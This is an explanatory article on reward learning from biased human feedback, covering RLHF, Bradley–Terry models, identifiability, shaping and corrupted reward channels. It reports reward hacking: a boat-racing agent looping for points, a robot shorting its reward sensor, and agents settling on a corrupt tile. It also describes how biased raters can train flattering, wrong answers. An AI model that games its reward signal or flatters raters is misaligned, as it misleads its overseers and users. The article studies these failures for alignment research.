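# Learning from biased human feedback: when the true reward can be recovered and when it cannot

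## The learning problem, and how bias differs from noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that scores its actions. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For most tasks people want machines to do well, such as answering medical questions or helping around the house, nobody knows how to write down the scoring rule, and rules that look reasonable tend to have loopholes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written rule with one that the agent infers from people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers have applied RLHF to robots and video games, and it became a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

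The learner has to infer what a person wants from their answers alone, but those answers also depend on how closely the person reads, what catches their eye and what they happen to enjoy. If these other influences vary at random from one answer to the next, their effect averages out with enough data, but if they push every answer the same way, the effect remains and the learner can settle with great confidence on something nobody wanted.

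### Reward, policy, return and regret

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the score for the step. The return of a whole episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

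$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

The true reward function $R^*$ represents what the person wants. The regret of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, the true reward lost by following $\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$. Because both terms are computed from $R^*$, a policy can be optimal for a learned reward function and still have large regret.

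A simpler version of the learning problem applies to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the complete answer $y$ as a single action, so an episode lasts one step and the return is the reward $r(x,y)$.

### Three kinds of feedback

The most direct way to get a reward from a person is to have them watch the agent and give a number, called a scalar rating. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe practical problems with this method. Scoring every action takes too much work, training stalls while waiting for the scores, and people struggle to rate consistently because they score each item with nothing to compare it to.

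In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two answers, or two clips of behaviour, and picks the better one, so each option gives a reference point for judging the other. This is generally easier than rating, but each label provides little information. Pairwise comparison is the usual feedback format for language models.

In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the learner infers a reward function that would explain what the person did. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires someone who can do the task well, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

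Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations don't measure $R^*$ directly. To infer the reward from them, a learner needs a feedback model, which is an assumption about how people's feedback depends on the true reward.

### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

Almost every kind of feedback amounts to a choice from a set of options. In a comparison the set has two members; in a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have taken. The most common feedback model treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, choosing option $c$ from the set $C$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its value $u(c)$:

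$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta u(c')}}.$$

The number $\beta\ge 0$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the best option. In between, they make mistakes, but less often when the mistake would lose more value. One way to derive the formula is to assume that the person perceives each scaled value $\beta u(c)$ with a fresh random error, drawn from a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), and then picks whichever option looks best.

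With two options and $\beta=1$ this becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 gives an even split, a gap of 1 gives 73% of choices to the better option, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model estimates the gap from these frequencies, so a more lopsided split gives a wider inferred gap.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to every score leaves every difference unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which answer is best. The scale is also a convention, since doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

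### From comparisons to a policy

Developers begin with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on answers written by people. The result serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Raters then compare pairs of model-written answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so as to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. If $y_i^w$ is the winner and $y_i^l$ the loser of comparison $i$, training maximises

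$$\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy, and $\tau>0$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike any that raters compared, where the reward model's scores deserve the least trust. The best policy for this objective has an explicit form:

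$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its learned reward.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, uses the formula above to express reward differences in terms of the policy's probabilities and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Liu and colleagues stress that it still relies on the Bradley–Terry link, so a distortion in the comparisons affects the policy directly, without first passing through a separate reward model.

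### A blunt answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user shows a chat assistant a business plan with a serious mistake in it. Answer A points out the mistake bluntly and is correct; its true reward is 1. Answer B praises the plan and is wrong; its true reward is 0. The raters like flattery, and they choose as if it were worth an extra 2. (The size of that bonus is invented. The general weakness is real enough: Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging language models favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check unaided.) Under Bradley–Terry, B wins with probability

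$$\sigma(0+2-1)=\sigma(1)=0.73.$$

Without the taste for flattery, B would win with probability $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. More than a quarter of the labels would then be wrong, but these errors are noise, and the fitted reward would still put A ahead by 1, the true difference. With the bias, the fitted reward puts B ahead by 1.

Training the policy increases its regret. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B with equal probability, so its regret is 0.5. With $\tau=1$, the optimised policy gives B with probability 0.73, and its regret rises to 0.73. With a weaker penalty, $\tau=0.1$, it gives B almost every time, and its regret is close to 1. The KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves towards B, the worse response.

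More labels do not help. For a fixed pair of answers, the standard large-sample formulas give these 95% margins of error around the expected values:

| Number of labels | Share won by B | Fitted $r(B)-r(A)$ | True $R^*(B)-R^*(A)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.44 | −1 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 ± 0.009 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | −1 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 ± 0.003 | 1.00 ± 0.014 | −1 |

More labels shrink the error bars, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value. No one can detect this error from the labels alone, because raters would also choose B with probability 0.73 if B were better by 1 and they were unbiased, if the answers were equally good and flattery earned a bonus of 1, or if A were better by 5 and flattery earned a bonus of 6. If $b$ is the bonus, the data determine only the sum $R^*(B)-R^*(A)+b=1$. The feasible set contains the reward functions that fit the feedback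 equally well, which here are all those that satisfy this equation for some admissible $b$.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a general version. In that model the log-odds of a choice equal $\eta+\beta\Delta^*$, where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in true reward, $\beta$ measures how much attention the rater pays, and $\eta$ is a default tendency unrelated to merit. If attention is constant and the default comes from a bonus $b_i$ attached to each answer, then Bradley–Terry fits the choices perfectly, with learned reward $r_i=\beta R_i^*+b_i$. No error remains to alert an analyst, but the learned reward ranks the worse answer higher whenever that answer's advantage in bonus exceeds $\beta$ times its deficit in true reward. Xing also shows that for any proposed reward function, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly, so a larger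 reward model or more labels of the same kind would not reveal which reward function is the true one.

Agreement among raters, a common check on label quality, doesn't help in the example either. Two raters drawn independently from the flattery-loving pool agree 61% of the time ($0.73^2+0.27^2$), exactly as often as two unbiased raters would. Comparing raters with a different group can at least raise a suspicion of bias. In one early language-model project that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers choosing among four options agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Carelessness or a systematic difference in what the two groups valued could produce that gap, and the agreement rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

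### Estimation and identification

Econometricians have long distinguished estimation, which concerns how much can be learned from finite data, from identification, which concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949, Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which the analyst knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can provide, and must determine whether the quantity of interest follows from it. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes the distinction as one between "how" to learn from data and "what" can be learned from them.

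In the example, the learner is given the exact value $\sigma(1)$. Reward-model training also reaches this value in the limit of infinite data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a weighted divergence between the real choice probabilities and the model's, so minimizing the loss recovers the real probabilities if some reward function can reproduce them. This solves the estimation problem, but the recovered quantity is the probability that raters choose B. Whether B is better is an identification problem. According to Manski, collecting more data cannot resolve such problems, and only better data can mitigate them.

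Assumptions can also narrow the feasible set. If the flattery bonus were known to lie between 0 and 3, the true advantage of A over B would lie between −1 and 2, so either could be better. If the bonus were assumed to be at most 0.5, B would have to be better by at least 0.5, which is a definite conclusion but a false one. Manski's law of decreasing credibility says that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions.

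The standard guarantees of reinforcement learning hold under noisy rewards because the algorithms average over samples. Policy-gradient methods, for instance, use sampled episodes to estimate the direction in which changing the policy would raise expected return. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that for REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient estimator, independent reward errors with mean zero leave the estimated direction correct on average and add only variance, which falls in proportion to $1/K$ when the learner averages over $K$ episodes. If the reward instead has a systematic error $b(s,a)$, the expected squared error of the estimate becomes $\tfrac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}+\lVert\nabla B\rVert^2$, where $B$ is the expected total discounted bias collected under the policy and $\nabla B$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Averaging over more episodes does not reduce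 the second term, which vanishes only if small changes to the policy leave the collected bias unchanged, as when every action earns the same bonus. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) proves that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also converges to the best policy when a corrected reward signal is right on average, though it needs more samples. Building that corrected signal requires knowing how the errors arise.

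Averaging can sometimes absorb a surprising amount of noise. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated Bradley–Terry labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have given, but the scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

Those labels, however, came from the same feedback model that the learner assumed. If raters are more or less random on some comparisons than the model assumes, that is also a bias, and it is easy to miss because it looks like ordinary carelessness. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and raters who have no taste for flattery. The raters pay close attention when they compare the second answer with the third, and little attention to the other two pairs. The better answer wins a majority of votes in every pair. But the second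 answer beats the third by such a wide margin, compared with the first answer's margins over the other two, that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second answer highest, even with unlimited labels.

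## Which errors in the reward change the best policy

Even unlimited answers from unbiased raters are consistent with more than one reward function, if only because comparisons can't determine a constant added to the reward. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat the feedback as a function $f$ of the reward, and what the learner needs, usually a best policy, as another function $g$. With unlimited data, the learner finds some $R'$ with $f(R')=f(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The ambiguity is harmless if every such $R'$ also has $g(R')=g(R^*)$.

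The same test applies to biases. A biased rater in effect replaces $R^*$ with another reward function. If the learner only needs a best policy, this is harmful only if the replacement has different best policies.

### Changes that preserve the best policy

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. With a KL penalty, the best policy can change, because doubling the learned reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$, and the policy moves further from its reference.

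Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change the best policy in a continuing task (one that never ends), because it raises every policy's discounted return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$.

The third change is potential-based shaping. It needs a reward that can also depend on the next state $s'$, and a function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to each state and zero to any state that ends the episode:

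$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the potentials in the added terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The potential of the second state enters with weight $+\gamma$ on the first step and $-\gamma$ on the second, and the potentials of later states cancel in the same way. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount.

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only at its destination may take very long to find it, so engineers add rewards for getting closer. If each step closer adds 1 and steps away subtract nothing, the robot can collect reward forever by going back and forth. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the shaping rewards along any path still total $-\Phi(s_0)$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that positive scaling and potential-based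 shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. They also traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that did not come from a potential.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is a special case of potential-based shaping, with $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. But this choice of $\Phi$ is impossible if some state ends the episode, because the potential there has to be zero.

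### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

In a single known environment, many more changes are safe. Suppose a person always acts optimally and the learner sees what they would do in every state. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward $R'$ fits these demonstrations exactly when some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the person's best actions and strict inequality for all others. So one can pick any values $\Psi$ for the states and any positive shortfall for each inferior action. The demonstrations reveal which actions are best, but a mistake could cost 0.01 or 1,000.

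Other kinds of feedback leave less of the reward undetermined. The table assumes unlimited data, a known $\beta$ where the person is Boltzmann-rational, and a fixed environment. Rewards for transitions that can never occur remain undetermined in every row.

| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
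| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of arbitrary fragments | Nothing that can occur |
| Noiseless comparisons | The scale, and in some environments the relative sizes of rewards |

In the first four rows, all rewards in the feasible set have the same best policies in that environment. The exception is the rater who never makes a mistake. Suppose this rater ranks outcome A over B and B over C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Now suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The coin toss is worth 5 on average, so B is better under the first reward and the coin toss is better under the second. A Boltzmann-rational rater with $\beta=1$ would reveal the difference by choosing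 A over B 73% of the time under the first reward and almost always under the second.

So noisy raters can be more informative than perfect ones, but the extra information comes only from the assumed shape of the noise. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. In Xing's example, raters with uneven attention made mistakes at rates that did not follow the assumed curve, and the fitted reward ranked the wrong answer first.

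### Observing the same person in many tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much less ambiguous a person's reward becomes when the learner watches that person in several tasks. The person has a fixed private reward for each state, each task adds its own known reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum. For example, a courteous driver is courteous both when parking and when overtaking.

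If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the person's private reward by binary search. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 to the person, on a scale from −1 to 1. In every task, the person can stay there forever or leave for a reference state worth 0. The first task leaves the reward unchanged, and the person stays, so the state is worth at least 0. The second subtracts 0.5 for each step spent in the state, and the person leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5. The third subtracts 0.25, and the person stays, so it is worth at least 0.25. Ten demonstrations narrow the interval to a width of 0.002. Each demonstration covers all the states at once, so larger problems don't need more demonstrations.

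The known charges give the reward a unit of measurement, which fixes its scale but leaves a constant undetermined. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions in their model lead to the same best policies in all tasks only if they differ by the same amount in every state. If rewards could also depend on transitions, potential-based shaping would remain undetermined too, since it preserves the best policy whatever the dynamics. Because these tasks never end, neither the constant nor the shaping affects what the learner should do.

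When the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner gets only one demonstration, but it can do well by copying it. For arbitrary sequences of tasks, Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that acts on the reward at the centre of the current feasible region and shrinks the region whenever the person corrects it. With $d$ unknown reward parameters and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

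All of this assumes that the demonstrations are optimal under $R^*$. If the person behaves in every task as though the reward were $R^*+b$, the binary search converges on $R^*+b$. More tasks remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing too few situations, but they don't remove a bias that the person has in every situation.

### When the dynamics change

A reward function that is good enough in one environment may lead to the wrong policy in another. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road, worth 3, or a shortcut across a field that is muddy half the time. One reward function gives the shortcut 0 when it is muddy and 10 when it is dry, while another gives it 5 in either case. Both give the shortcut an expected reward of 5, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them, and the robot should take the shortcut whichever one it uses. If the field is muddy nine days out of ten in a wet season, the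 shortcut's expected reward falls to 1 under the first function, and the robot should take the road, but it stays at 5 under the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem has no limit. For any expected rewards we choose for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function in the feasible set produces exactly those values in the new environment. The theorem covers any feedback that depends on the reward only through the long-run value of each action, which includes demonstrations. It requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and action would rule out the first function, but that wouldn't help if the person really does mind the mud. Comparisons of separate crossings would settle whether the person minds it, because raters would see muddy and dry crossings side by side.

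Even without chance events, optimal demonstrations do not show how the person ranks the actions they never take. If the preferred route closes, the learned reward may therefore order the remaining routes arbitrarily.

### Choosing from the feasible set

Most algorithms deal with a feasible set by returning one of its members and treating it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that nothing justifies this choice, and that the user gets no estimate of how wrong it might be. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $L(r,x)$ the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, they choose

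$$\arg\min_x\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}L(r,x),$$

the decision whose worst case is least bad. The worst-case loss of that decision also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the purpose at hand.

Lazzati and Metelli simulate a driver named Alice who cares about three kinds of object on a road. The learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in expected return is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible values run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy she prefers. Lazzati and Metelli choose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible value could be wrong by up to 1.64.

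When the decision is which reward function to choose, the best choice may lie outside the feasible set, the set of rewards that fit the feedback. If only the reward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit, the point that minimises the largest distance to either is (0.5, 0.5), which does not fit. Choosing it is still a sensible hedge, but it guarantees a limit on the distance to the true reward only if the true reward is in the feasible set. A bias that the feedback model omits can put the true reward outside that set.

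### Harsh raters and flattered raters

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the episode ends after the answer. The potential of the next state is therefore zero, and potential-based shaping just adds an offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

Some biases shift the reward of every answer to a prompt $x$ by the same amount $b(x)$. Suppose raters dislike legal questions and take 2 points off every answer to one. In a comparison, both answers lose 2 points, so the choice probability stays the same. With scalar ratings, the learned reward includes this penalty, but the penalty doesn't affect which answer is best. In the formula for the KL-penalised policy, it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\tau}$, which the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels.

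A bonus for flattery depends on the answer, so it cancels only when both answers flatter equally. In the business-plan example, only one answer flattered, and its bonus of 2 reversed the ranking. The effect of a bias on a given prompt depends on how much the bias differs between the available answers, so even a very large bias can be harmless if it is the same for all of them.

Prompt-only offsets matter when someone uses the absolute level of the reward. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) train a policy to serve its main users while keeping a protected group's average reward above a fixed minimum. That group's comparisons cannot show whether the policy meets the minimum, because adding an offset $b(x)$ to the reward can change the average without changing any comparison. Requiring the policy to improve on the reference policy by some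 margin avoids the problem because the offset cancels in the difference, but this is a different requirement.

An offset that depends only on the prompt can change the best policy in longer conversations, because each answer influences the next prompt. A learner that adds up rewards over several turns can raise its total by steering the user towards prompts with a high offset. For example, if the reward still contains the raters' dislike of legal questions, the learner can score higher by steering the user away from legal topics.

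### Generous raters in a task with an end

Adding a constant bonus to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, but it can in a task that ends, because the agent can collect more of the bonus by not finishing.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal three steps away gives 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. A generous rater adds 2 to every step, so an ordinary step now gives 1. The last row of the table shows the same task, except that reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode.

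| Behaviour | True return | Return with +2 a step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the goal and finish | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Wander forever | −100 | 100 |
| Go to the goal, restart, repeat | 230 | 430 |

The learner avoids the goal, and its regret is about 107. In the version that restarts, the bonus adds 200 to both options, so going to the goal remains best. Given the potential, the bonus would be harmless in the version that ends only if the final step earned an extra 200 to make up for all the bonuses the agent gives up by stopping, but it earned an extra 2.

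Researchers already knew that loops with positive reward could trap a learner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) connected this problem to human trainers' habit of giving more positive than negative reward. In records of 46 people training programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 had given more positive reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their programs could not clear ten lines a game.

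They then fitted 19 reward functions to the car trainers' feedback and trained new agents on them with different discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents generally collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones. However, the trainers had originally taught an agent that maximised only its immediate reward. For such an agent, a positive signal means only that the move was good, so some of the failure may come from adding up signals that the trainers didn't intend to be added.

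A second experiment avoided that mismatch. Each of 42 people trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze, and the robot used its assigned discount factor throughout, so trainers could see the effect and adjust. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 fitted reward functions contained a loop with positive total reward. Trainers did adapt somewhat, with most giving more punishment than reward at discount factors of 0.99 and above.

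One remedy is to lower the discount factor. In the example above, going to the goal becomes best again once the discount factor falls below about 0.91. But a lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, so it needs guidance at nearly every step. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried the other remedy, sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. The improvement was smaller for agents that updated their estimates mainly near their current position, because they often failed to find the best policy, which is the policy the argument about constants applies to.

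Switching to comparisons does not necessarily solve the problem. If raters compare clips of equal length and neither clip reaches the end of the task, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both returns by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison. The fitted reward can therefore include any constant, even if the raters are unbiased. If the task can end, that constant can determine whether the agent ever finishes it.

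## Why the reward cannot be recovered if any bias is possible

Every recovery result so far depends on a model of how feedback relates to the true reward. If feedback may depart from the true reward in any way, no amount of data can identify that reward. Researchers have proved this both for rewards that an agent receives and for behaviour that a learner watches.

### Rewards from an unreliable source

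*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from agents that earn high rewards for bad behaviour. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it scored well but lost every race. An imagined household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. A human supervisor who misjudges or is deceived causes the same problem, because the reward the agent receives differs from the one it should have received.

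Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process adds one ingredient to the ordinary kind, a corruption function $C$. The true reward $R^*(s)$ depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1. In state $s$ the agent observes

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(R^*(s)\big).$$

Where the source is reliable, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, $C_s(r)=1$ for every $r$. The raters' taste for flattery fits too if each state is a prompt together with an answer, since $C$ then raises the reward of flattering answers and leaves the others unchanged. Because $C$ is fixed, a state gives the same observed reward on every visit, so the error is pure bias.

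The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues therefore judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it would have in any possible world.

### Two worlds with the same observations

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same.

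Take any world with true reward $R^*$ and corruption $C$. In the mirror world, the true reward is $1-R^*(s)$, so the best states become the worst, and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies the old corruption: $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The agent in the mirror world observes

$$C^-_s\big(1-R^*(s)\big)=C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)=\hat R(s),$$

exactly what it would observe in the original. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves in the same way in both worlds.

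Let $G$ be the policy's expected true reward over $t$ steps in the original world, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get there. Each step's rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so the policy gets $t-G$ in the mirror world, where the best possible total is $t-m$. Its regrets are

$$\underbrace{M-G}_{\text{original}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m}_{\text{mirror}}.$$

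These two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever the policy does, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. We choose the original world to be the one with the largest gap $M-m$. That gap is the most regret any policy could have in any world, which proves the theorem.

The shower robot makes this concrete. Suppose its sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
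| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| True reward, original world | 0 | 0.6 |
| True reward, mirror world | 1 | 0.4 |

In the original world the sensor fails in the shower, while in the mirror world it works there but reads 0.2 too high in the kitchen. A robot loses 0.6 a step if it stays in the shower in the original world or in the kitchen in the mirror world. If it divides its time equally between the two rooms, it loses 0.3 a step in either world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss across the two worlds.

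The factor of one half understates the problem when there are more than two states. Suppose the agent can move to any of $n$ states at each step. However it divides its time, it spends at most $1/n$ of it in at least one state. In one possible world, that state has a true reward of 1, all the others have 0, and the corruption function produces the same observations as before. The agent's average regret in that world is at least $1-1/n$. Visiting states at random never does worse than this, so no agent has a better worst case than one that ignores its rewards. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

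Other kinds of feedback have the same problem. For comparisons, Xing proved that any reward function can be reconciled with the observed choices by some set of default tendencies. A 2026 proof shows that a biased user can be indistinguishable from an unbiased one.

### A few corrupt states are enough

The theorem assumes that a reward source can go wrong in every conceivable way, which nobody believes. Everitt and colleagues agree, and call their theorem "not surprising", because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. The useful question is how much we have to assume before the agent can do well.

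The paper assumes a limit on the number of corrupt states. Some states are known to be safe, and at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. If the error never exceeded some small $\varepsilon$, an agent that stayed in the state with the highest observed reward would lose at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward per step. But the error is large in all of the paper's examples, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

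They also make the environment easy. The agent can reach every state and stay there as long as it likes, and good states are plentiful. For every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even so, their Theorem 16 shows that two natural kinds of agent can fail almost completely. One maximises the observed reward, as standard reinforcement learning does. The other is Bayesian and accounts for the possibility that a few states are corrupt. It treats the observed reward only as evidence, updates the probability of each possible world as observations come in, and maximises the expected true reward. For $n$ risky states, of which as few as two may be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which both agents have a worst-case average regret of $1-1/n$ in the long run.

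Suppose there are ten risky states, which are rooms with observed rewards of 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2 and so on up to 1 in room 10. If no room is corrupt, room 10 is the best. But the observations would be the same if rooms 1 and 10 were corrupt and their true rewards were 1 and 0.1. Both worlds satisfy every assumption. In the second world, an agent that settles in room 10 gets 0.1 a step when it could have had 1. It loses 0.9 a step, and no policy could do worse given these rewards.

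A more suspicious agent does no better. Suppose the Bayesian agent considers a perfect score too good to be true and settles in room 9. In another possible world, rooms 1 and 9 are corrupt, with true rewards of 1 and 0.1, and the regret is again 0.9. The proof works like this for any favourite room. If the favourite has the lowest observed reward, that reward may simply be correct. Otherwise, the favourite and the lowest room may be the corrupt pair. (The proof does need the agent to have a single favourite once it has visited every room, which all but a few very even-handed priors guarantee.)

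The example needs two corrupt rooms. If at most one could be corrupt, room 10 would be a safe choice. If its true reward were low, it would be the one corrupt room, and every other room's true reward would match its observed reward. That would leave too many bad rooms to satisfy the assumption that good ones are plentiful. So the assumptions help, but they don't guarantee a safe choice if two rooms can be corrupt.

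### Why the Bayesian agent cannot learn its way out

Let $\mu$ be the world with no corruption, $\mu'$ the world where rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, and $h$ everything the agent has observed. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\mu'\mid h)}{P(\mu\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid\mu')}{P(h\mid\mu)}\times\frac{P(\mu')}{P(\mu)}.$$

The observations are equally likely in both worlds, so the first factor on the right equals 1 however long $h$ becomes. If the agent initially assigns $\mu$ a thousand times the probability of $\mu'$, it still does after a million visits to room 10.

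Everitt and colleagues argue that the reward cannot be recovered because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every measurement of the shower's value comes from a broken sensor. Safe states don't help, because the agent learns nothing about the shower by visiting them. They also show that decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the shower while it is in the kitchen, can remove the problem.

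The theorem concerns the worst case, whereas a Bayesian agent aims to do well on average under its prior. If worlds like $\mu'$ are a thousand times rarer than worlds like $\mu$, settling in room 10 loses about 0.0009 a step on average and is a good decision. But the agent has no protection against a mistaken prior. If $\mu'$ is common, no observation will correct the agent's view.

Bad cases can also be expected more often than chance would suggest, because an agent that maximises the observed reward will go to a sensor stuck at its maximum wherever that sensor is. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. One, two or four other tiles are worth 0.9, and the rest are worth 0.1. After a million steps, agents trained with Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 but an average true reward between 0.01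 and 0.03, because they had found the corrupt tile and stayed there. Agents that picked at random among tiles with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation, generally did much better.

### Planners and rewards

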